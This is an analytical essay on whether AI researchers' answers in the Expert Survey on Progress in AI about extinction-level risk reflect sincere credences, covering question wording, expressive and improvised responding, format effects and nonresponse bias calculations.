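# Do expert survey answers about AI catastrophe reflect sincere belief or expressive signalling?

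## What AI researchers were asked about extinction, and two doubts about their answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, sends them to people who have recently published at the field's leading venues. Much of the survey is about when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every human job. The best-known result comes from a smaller part about what advanced AI will do to humanity. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

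Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept the questions nearly identical. TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* described the 2023 round as the largest survey of its kind. The team invites authors by name. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 people took part. In 2023 it added four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR), found email addresses for 20,066 authors and heard back from 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in October 2025. A preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had reported the 2023 results almost two years earlier.

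The 2024 results do not seem to have been published as of early December 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote shortly after the journal article came out in late 2025, lists them as "coming soon". The newest published ESPAI answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### The wording of the questions

The 2023 survey asked each person about extinction twice. Everyone received a question about long-run impact, which began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, means machines that can do any task better and more cheaply than a human worker, with no human help. The question continued, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be ..." Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid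 growth in human flourishing)" through good, neutral and bad to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The familiar 5% is the median share given to the "extremely bad" outcome.

At the end of the survey each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three open with "What probability do you put on" and all three name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Between the opening and the outcome they differ:

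- The general version has "future AI advances causing".
- The control version has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing".
- The dated version, new in 2023, repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

"AI catastrophe" is a convenient short name for the outcome in these three questions. In 2023 about half of the participants got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. That random split explains why each question has far fewer answers than the survey has participants. It does not mean that people refused to answer. Grace and colleagues give these results:

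| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI catastrophe, general version | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI catastrophe, control version | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI catastrophe, dated version | not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

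The direct questions had small samples in 2022. Only 149 people answered the general version, so it matters that the median was the same a year later with nearly nine times as many respondents. The only large change in the table is the fall in the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, from 14% to 9%. This is hard to read as a sign that researchers had grown calmer, because the mean on the general version rose slightly over the same months.

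The control version had the highest median, even though it describes only one way the general version's outcome could happen, so the wording clearly has some effect.

Newspapers tend to shorten all this to "a 5% chance of extinction", which omits that respondents were told to assume HLMI will exist when answering the long-run question, and that none of the four questions is about extinction alone. Grace chose the broader wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people remain alive. She concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell from the answers how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. Some of them mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small share of the probability.

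The typical respondent did not expect disaster either. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents gave the "extremely good" outcome a mean probability of 23%, well over twice the figure for "extremely bad", and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

### Why a median of 5% sits beside a mean of 16%

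The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose seven researchers answer the general question with 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is the fourth answer, 5%, and the mean is about 16%. If the highest answer had been 99% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen above 20%, but the median would still have been 5%.

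The real answers are lopsided in the same way, because none can be below zero and a minority are very high. On the general version of the question in 2023, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers scatter around the mean, was 23 percentage points, more than the mean.

The 5% figure is a median, and respondents can disagree widely around a median. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so only about one in five chose a number from 5% to just under 10%. One in ten said 25% or more. The summary "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" therefore describes the middle respondent, but hardly any of those who gave the lowest or highest estimates.

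### What a cheap answer can and cannot show

AI Impacts collects the probabilities that respondents enter in a survey. Most readers want to know the respondents' credences, the probabilities they give to claims in their own thinking, whatever they say aloud. People's behaviour normally gives some evidence of their credences. A homeowner who puts 5% on a flood this year will buy insurance at one price and turn it down at a higher one, so her choice is evidence of a credence she might not tell a neighbour. The survey provides no behavioural evidence of this kind.

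Respondents lose little by answering the extinction question carelessly. Participants in 2023 received $50 whatever they answered, so a careful estimate earned no more than a careless one. AI Impacts anonymised the responses, so a foolish number would not embarrass the person who gave it. Nobody will be able to check the answers soon, either. The same survey asked when AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the respondents as a group gave it at least an even chance by 2028, so anyone who answered that question can find out within a few years how well they did. The dated version of the extinction question runs until 2123, and the other versions have no date. If the worst happened, there might be nobody left to check the answers. Survival would be only weak evidence against an estimate of 5%, since a person who gives that estimate also expects humanity to survive.

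People may answer a survey honestly even when they would lose nothing by making up a number. They lose nothing by being honest either, and an anonymous form removes some of the usual reasons for shading the truth. The lack of a penalty shows only that the survey's procedure does little to push people to report their credences, and whether they report them anyway depends on the people.

### Two doubts

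Critics of the 5% figure often say that it "doesn't reflect what AI researchers think". That complaint can mean two quite different things.

One doubt is whether the respondents represent the field. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If they worry more or less about AI than those who didn't, the median answer misrepresents the field, even if every respondent answered honestly.

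The second doubt is whether respondents meant their answers. A person might type 5% to show that they take safety seriously, in the hope of influencing policy, or because they were asked for a number and 5% looked reasonable. Such answers could make the median misleading even if every invited researcher had replied.

An invented group of ten researchers, A to J, shows how much these differ. The first row below gives their actual credences in AI catastrophe, which have a median of 1%.

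| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1% |
| Answers if only H, I and J reply | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5% |
| Answers if all reply but E, F and G overstate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5% |

In the second row, everyone who answers is honest, but only H, I and J respond, because they find the topic interesting and the other seven have deadlines. The published median is 5%. In the third row, all ten respond, but E, F and G, who each privately think 1%, write 5% because a lower number would feel like siding with people who laugh at the whole subject. The published median is again 5%.

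A reader who sees only the headline cannot tell these two surveys apart, but they need different remedies. If the problem is nonresponse, the survey team should follow up with A to G until they reply, and the median will drop to 1%. If the problem is overstatement, there is nobody left to follow up with. More invitations and reminders would bring in more answers of the same kind, and only changing what people gain or lose by their answers could help. Rewarding H, I and J for honesty would change nothing in the second row, because they were already honest.

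Either fault could also push the figure down. Worried researchers might skip the survey, or might give a low number to avoid sounding alarmist. The two faults could occur together and partly cancel out. The group of ten shows only that either fault alone can make the headline figure wrong by a factor of five.

Which doubt matters more depends on why someone cites the figure. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's first reason for publishing researchers' guesses is to answer the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. For that purpose, nonresponse hardly matters. On the long-run question in 2023, more than 1,500 people gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If even a good part of them meant it, the claim is false, even if the majority who didn't respond would all have answered zero. But if the respondents were only signalling, the rebuttal loses most of its force.

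A statement about what the typical AI researcher believes is harder to support than one about the people surveyed, because it requires a sample that resembles the field as well as honest answers. The two are easily confused. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of those questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The headline refers to AI researchers, although the finding covers only those questioned.

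Using the 5% as an estimate of the danger itself, for example in a cost-benefit calculation, requires the answers to be reliable as well as sincere. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects to a senior Anthropic researcher's public estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. She argues that the percentage sounds scientific and so gives authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Her objection would also apply to a survey that every researcher had answered sincerely. Grace and colleagues partly agree with her. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled forecasters, and that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

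## Belief, expression, strategy and improvisation in a stated probability

Four researchers could answer 5% to the extinction question for four different reasons. The first thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is about 5% and reports it as well as she can, which is a sincere answer. The second privately thinks it is closer to 1% but writes 5% out of loyalty to colleagues who worry about AI, which is expressive responding. The third also thinks 1% but writes 5% because a higher published median might bring in money for safety research, which is strategic reporting. The fourth has never formed a view and improvises, writing 5% because he has to enter a number and 5% looks sensible.

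Of the four, only the woman who believes 5% has told the survey team her credence. A reward for honesty could still lead the two who privately think 1% to report it, but could not elicit a credence from the improviser, who has none.

### Hard cases

A researcher might believe the probability of AI catastrophe is 5% because everyone she eats lunch with believes it. She has never worked through the arguments, and at a different laboratory she would probably have ended up at 0.1%. Her answer is still sincere, however poor her reasons, because she would plan around that figure and repeat it to a stranger. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser might partly agree that her answer is also a signal of membership. In *Beliefs as Signals* (2017), he argues that some real beliefs serve to show other people what sort of person the believer is, as well as to track the world.

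In *Disagreement or Badmouthing?* (2021), Michael Hannon argues that much of what partisans say about politics is cheering and booing rather than a report of what they believe, much as a football fan shouts that the referee is blind without believing it. A researcher could use a percentage in the same way. An answer is therefore expressive when the stated number differs from the one the person believes, even if that belief has a social origin. Experiments that pay partisans for accurate answers depend on this difference, since payment may stop someone cheering but gives a person who sincerely believes what she picked up from her peers no reason to change her answer.

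Expressive and strategic answers both misstate a credence, and the same person may have both motives. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether they depend on someone reading the answer. Suppose the survey team announced that it would delete all the results unread. A researcher who had planned to inflate his number to influence a legislature would no longer have a reason to, but one who found it distasteful to type "1%" might find it just as distasteful as before.

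People can also report a lower probability than they believe. The economist Timur Kuran uses "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he extends the idea to what people claim to know and believe. His best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where so many people hid their discontent that hardly anyone foresaw how fast the regimes would fall in 1989. A researcher who privately puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 30% but writes 5% to avoid looking like a crank would be doing the same thing.

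Such caution had some basis in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A worried researcher might have expected colleagues to dismiss her concerns in the same way, although the respondents were probably thinking of the general public.

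Hiding of this kind is a defensive form of strategic reporting, meant to influence how colleagues treat the respondent. Anonymity should reduce it by protecting the respondent's reputation, but should not reduce lobbying, since people can raise or lower a published median without giving their names. Kuran's mechanism could therefore have distorted the anonymous ESPAI answers only if respondents distrusted the promise of anonymity or had hidden their views for so long that they did it by habit.

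The distinction between a sincere answer and an improvised one is the hardest to draw, because a person can sincerely hold a view and still make up the number they attach to it. The economist Ezra Karger gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview from September 2024. A New York Times journalist had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards lower risk, and then offered "maybe like 15%". Her optimism can be taken as sincere, but 15% is three times the median AI researcher's answer, and she seems to have chosen it because it felt low.

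The table shows how four changes to a survey should affect each kind of answer. "Reworded" means asked in different words with the same meaning, and "asked again" means asked some months later, with no important news in between.

| Kind of answer | Survey team pays for accuracy | Anonymity is stronger | Question is reworded | Same person is asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Little change | No change | Little change | About the same number |
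| Expressive | Moves towards the credence | Moves towards the credence, unless the person is cheering for their own benefit | Moves if the new wording makes the group's side harder to see | About the same number while the loyalty lasts |
| Strategic | Moves only if the payment outweighs the hoped-for effect | Moves if the person was hiding from colleagues, stays if they were lobbying | Little change while the useful answer stays obvious | About the same number while the aim lasts |
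| Improvised | More effort, perhaps a new number, in no predictable direction | No change | Can move a long way | Often a different number |

Rewording and repeating questions is the best way to detect improvised answers, but a poor way to tell sincere answers from expressive or strategic ones, because respondents who answer out of loyalty or calculation may be as consistent as sincere ones. Grace's team has never paid ESPAI respondents for accuracy, but it has reworded the survey's questions in every round.

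### Answers made up on the spot

Political scientists were studying improvised answers long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but the totals barely changed.

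Converse noticed that answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 about as well as they predicted answers from 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, four years should have brought more change than two. The pattern fitted a population in which a minority held firm views and never switched, while everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin. He later called the second group's answers "non-attitudes".

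Converse's findings make the steady ESPAI medians less reassuring. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome has been 5% in three rounds, and some other medians have been just as steady. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Grace and colleagues count the similarity across surveys as part of their evidence that most researchers see a nontrivial risk. But Converse's totals were also steady, even though individuals' answers changed. Each ESPAI round drew on a new list of authors, so nobody knows whether an individual researcher would give the same number twice.

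Vague questions may have caused some of the switching. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that a person with settled views still has to guess what a vague question means, and may guess differently next time. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague in the same way. A researcher might count a comfortable world run by machines as disempowerment one year and not the next, without changing her mind about what will happen.

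John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a gentler account than Converse's in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They proposed that most people have no finished opinion on an issue, but hold several considerations, some on each side. When an interviewer asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, which depend on the wording, the previous questions and the week's news. Zaller and Feldman also had interviewers ask people what they were thinking about as they answered. Those who mentioned considerations on both sides were more likely to give a different answer in a later interview.

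On this account, respondents draw on real considerations even when they come up with the number on the spot, and the averages can carry information about a group whose members have no fixed opinions. Question order also matters. AI Impacts explains that in 2023 half of the respondents rated everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Respondents who have just thought about deepfakes may well have different things in mind when they reach the extinction question than respondents who have just estimated when robots will fold laundry.

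Some of the ESPAI answers may have been improvised. In 2023, 621 respondents said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the form's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". Their median for AI catastrophe was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts cites this to show that worried enthusiasts are not inflating the headline figure, and it is good evidence for that. But it also suggests that the 5% does not reflect settled credences, because people who have barely considered a question can hardly have had a credence ready. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

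While cleaning the data, Grace and colleagues found that 196 participants, about 7% of the total, had at least once given an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Those answers were slips or misreadings. The other 93% avoided this mistake, so the typical respondent was at least paying attention.

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people who write 50% often mean "who knows?" rather than a numerical probability. The surplus of 50s was larger when people filled in a blank than when they marked a printed scale from 0 to 100. On a question where most answers are low, these 50s inflate the mean. If ten respondents in a hundred wrote 50% to mean "no idea", they would hardly move the median but would add five percentage points to the mean, nearly a third of the 16.2% mean on the general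 version of the extinction question.

The same habit might explain an oddity in the 2023 results. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9% on the long-run question, well below the 16.2% on the general version. If anything it should have been higher, since respondents to the long-run question had to assume that HLMI will exist, and its worst category was at least as broad. But the long-run question had five boxes that had to add up to 100%, and a person with no idea might put 20% in each, but 50% in the general version's single box.

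### Seventy years between tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI is in forecasts of when machines will be able to do human work, not in answers about extinction. One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines will be able to do every task, which is the survey's definition of HLMI, and a separate group of 774 estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This gap of 69 years also had counterparts in earlier rounds, of 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

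Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who had just thought of a job that is hard to automate may still have had it in mind when they reached the main question, as Zaller and Feldman would predict. Some may also have believed that a job is more than the sum of its tasks, in which case their answers were consistent.

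It is hard to see how expressive or strategic motives could produce such a gap, because no faction in AI research is organised around the distinction between tasks and occupations.

A second comparison is cleaner because the event is identical and only the question format differs. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace's team gives the two equal weight to arrive at the familiar date of 2047.

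Yet the forecasts were not arbitrary. Even the question format that produced the longer forecast gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, and the change was visible despite a wording effect that doubled the forecast wait.

The extinction questions were less sensitive than this to rewording, at least within ESPAI. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control of AI and 5% for the general version, but this exaggerates the difference. Because most people answer in round numbers, the median doubled when only a few more people in every hundred gave 10% or more. On the control version 51.4% did, compared with slightly fewer than half on the other versions.

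The means, 19.4% for the control version and 16.2% for the other, are a better guide. With samples of this size, they differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The control version has the higher mean even though it is narrower and so cannot be more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this mistake in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), where a detailed story can seem more likely than a broader one that contains it. Naming a mechanism probably helped respondents picture the disaster.

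### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public. Karger and colleagues questioned 912 American college graduates for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report mainly about a forecasting tournament. When asked to answer in percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity will go extinct by 2100 from any cause and 2% that AI will be the cause.

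In a follow-up, the team first showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

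The examples and the format changed together, so we can't tell which had more effect, though the format may have contributed. Pighin (2023) reviews experiments in which people judge a risk to be more likely when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" has to state a smaller probability. But the size of this effect varies between studies, and it would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 600,000.

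The examples seem the more likely cause. Karger told 80,000 Hours that his team later repeated the exercise without the lowest of them, and several people chose the lowest number left. He could not decide whether they were badly calibrated or "just trying to tell you that they think the risk is very low". If the latter, they sincerely ranked AI extinction as less likely than anything on the list, but they took the number itself from the list.

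Percentages are not stable among the public either. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier poll of Americans on extinction from AI by 2100, in which the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%. That median is more than seven times the one among Karger's graduates, though the two samples differed.

As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the method on experts to see whether AI researchers' answers would collapse in the same way. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to their respondents "at some scale", and suggest that quantitative training might reduce it. The reduction would have to be very large to keep the answers close to their original values, since even an effect of three orders of magnitude instead of six would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

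As part of AI Impacts' reply to this worry in its *FAQ*, Grace argues that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Karger's graduates complicate this argument, because their median for extinction from any cause was 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. But we can't tell from the median which graduates changed their answers. About half had started at or below 5%, and if all of them had switched to minuscule numbers, the median could have fallen that far while the rest kept their original answers.

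Grace also asks what the higher answers could mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also clumsy attempts at tiny numbers. This is the strongest part of the reply. It supports the claim that a large minority of respondents see a serious risk, but it does less to support the median. On the long-run question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If all of them meant something like one in a million, the median would still be 5%. Roughly 20 in every 100 respondents chose a number from 5% to just under 10%. If 9 of those 20 also meant one in a million, more than half of all respondents would have meant that, and the median would be about one in a million.

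The reply adds that the effect has turned up only once, to Grace's knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. Both points are fair. Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a bee or wasp sting kills a given American. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised her estimate to about 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but such questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which format makes people more accurate. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people favoured some formats over others.

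Finally, Grace expects that if examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, researchers who had thought longest about AI would give lower numbers, since they would already have come across such examples. They give slightly higher ones. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a lot about a danger because they already fear it.

Most respondents probably meant, roughly, that disaster is unlikely but should not be dismissed. The questionnaire's design probably had a considerable influence on their choice of 5% rather than 2% or 0.5%.

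### Sincere and wrong

Even a survey free of all these problems would measure only what researchers believe. One forecast from the 2023 survey can now be checked against events. The survey asked when AI, given a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

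On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean community blog certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

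The proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition, because humans provided more input. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The same report contrasts this with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. After that release, it is hard to defend a forecast that the strict condition will take another 24 years to meet.

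One early success does not refute such a forecast, since an even chance within 27 years leaves some chance within three. Still, the typical respondent clearly expected much slower progress in mathematics. Their error does not suggest that the researchers lied. They had no side to support and little to gain from a wrong date, so their poor forecast was presumably their best guess.

An insincere answer can also be accurate by luck. A researcher who privately thinks 1% but writes 5% out of loyalty may be closer to the truth than his honest colleagues. Accuracy incentives and stronger anonymity can at best get researchers to report the probability they believe. The forecast about mathematics is a reason to doubt that researchers' beliefs about extinction are accurate, but it isn't evidence of whether their probabilities are too high or too low.

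## Who answers the surveys, and how far that could move the results

About 85% of the researchers who received an ESPAI invitation in 2023 answered no questions. Grace's team wrote to 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question. When an invited person does not take the survey at all, survey researchers call it unit nonresponse. Item nonresponse is the smaller loss when a participant skips a question or leaves before reaching it.

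Nonresponse biases a survey only when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. If the 2,778 respondents had been chosen at random, they would represent the other 15,681 very well. Critics often treat the 15% response rate as decisive, and defenders reply that it is normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But many surveys with normal response rates are biased, so a normal rate doesn't show that this one is unbiased.

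### How small a difference would matter

Let r be the share of invited people who respond, A their average answer, and B the average answer the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is rA + (1 − r)B. Subtracting this from A gives the bias in the published figure:

bias = (1 − r) × (A − B)

The bias in a survey's average is the share of people who didn't respond times the gap between the average answers of responders and nonresponders. The formula also works for the percentage of people who give a particular answer, since a percentage is an average of ones and zeros.

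On the long-run question in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Because that is more than half, the well-known median is at least 5%. If only 48.6% of the nonresponders would have said 5% or more, the gap between respondents and nonresponders is 9.2 percentage points, the bias is 0.85 × 9.2, or 7.8 points, and exactly half of all invited researchers are at 5% or above. With any larger gap, the median for all invited researchers drops below 5%.

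The same scenario requires only a modest difference in reply rates. Researchers at 5% or above would have replied 17.4% of the time and everyone else 12.7%, making the first group 1.37 times as likely to reply. The table shows what would be needed for the true share to be even lower.

| True share at 5% or above | Their reply rate | Everyone else's reply rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.8% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1 |
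| 50% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 1.37 |
| 40% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 7.1% | 12.3 |

The scenario in the second row could easily happen, but the one in the last row could not, because no email survey gets 87% of any large group of busy people to reply. The 2023 data therefore give much firmer support to the claim that a sizeable minority of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome than to the claim that most do. For the true median to be 10%, the next round number, the bias would have to run in the other direction and be somewhat stronger, with researchers whose estimates were below 10% being 1.63 times as likely to reply as the rest.

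The economist Charles Manski developed another approach, which makes no assumptions about the nonresponders. The true share at 5% or above would be 8.7% if every nonresponder would have answered below 5%, and 93.6% if they would all have answered 5% or more. The gap between these bounds equals the nonresponse share, here 85 points, whatever the respondents said. The bounds on the median are useless because nonresponders are a majority and could put it anywhere from 0% to 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the 15,681 people who didn't respond.

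The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the bias identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) to show how little a large sample helps:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of people who respond, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across everyone invited, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person replies. The number of replies enters the formula only through f, so if Grace's team had invited twice as many researchers and received twice as many replies, the error from a given correlation would have been the same.

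Meng also calculated the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate, roughly f / ((1 − f) × ρ²). For ESPAI 2023, f is 0.15. If ρ is 0.05, a correlation too weak to see in a scatter plot, the survey's 2,778 responses are about as accurate as a random sample of 71 people. For a share near one half, the error is about 6 percentage points, three times the margin of error pollsters would normally quote for this many answers. A correlation of 0.066 produces the scenario in which the true share is only 50%. Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election, where a correlation of about 0.005 would make answers from 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

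Means are also affected, though less. With a standard deviation of 23 points on the general version of the extinction question, a correlation of 0.05 would inflate the mean by 2.7 points, so a published 16.2% would correspond to a true mean of about 13.5%.

These calculations show how easily the results could be biased, but not whether they are. The correlation could be zero or negative, and if it is negative, the published figures are too low.

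### What the invitation gave away

Grace's team tried to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting their decision to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly could still easily have found a reason to refuse by looking further, because the email named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had received considerable press coverage.

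In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace describes an informal test of whether the affiliations mattered. In 2022 she sent out invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Before the later reminders, each logo combination had a response rate of 8% or 9%. She was changing other parts of the email at the same time and says it was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates also do not imply similar respondents, because a logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten dismissive ones without changing the rate.

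Some people did refuse to take the survey because of its content. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the best-known case in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told him that he had declined because many of the questions took the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. If many researchers shared his reaction, the survey would lose sceptics and the median would be too high.

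In 2024 Grace added a link through which people could quickly say why they were not taking part. Only twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands. Two of the twelve said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts suggests that this might correspond to about 10% of nonrespondents, but doubts the share is that high and concludes that the effect on the results would be small in any case.

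Suppose that 10% of the nonresponders stayed away for such reasons and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents. By the bias identity, the true share answering 5% or above would then be 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. If the proportion were instead two in twelve, as in the tiny poll, the share would be 49.6%, just under half, and the median would fall below 5%. The effect must be small only if the proportion is nearer 10% than 17%, and twelve replies are too few to establish that.

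Critics also object to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which have supported work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular funder, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias if the aim were to introduce bias. This seems right about recruitment, since a funder's preferences would be more likely to affect which questions are asked than whether experts respond.

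### Who left, and who came for the money

Another complaint is that unconcerned researchers gave up in irritation when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 2,650 of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey finished it, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% leave early and the least worried 5% of those remaining skip the final extinction question. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

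Dropout could have moved the 2022 results further, because only 536 of the 738 participants finished the survey. If the 202 who left had all been less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median on the closing questions would lie near the 31st percentile of the recorded answers. That is far-fetched, but only the 2023 survey had a reassuring completion rate.

Grace also uses the completion rate as evidence about unit nonresponse. She argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions on extinction, more participants would have quit when they reached those questions. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a questionnaire, with $50 on offer, has more reason to continue than someone glancing at an email has to start.

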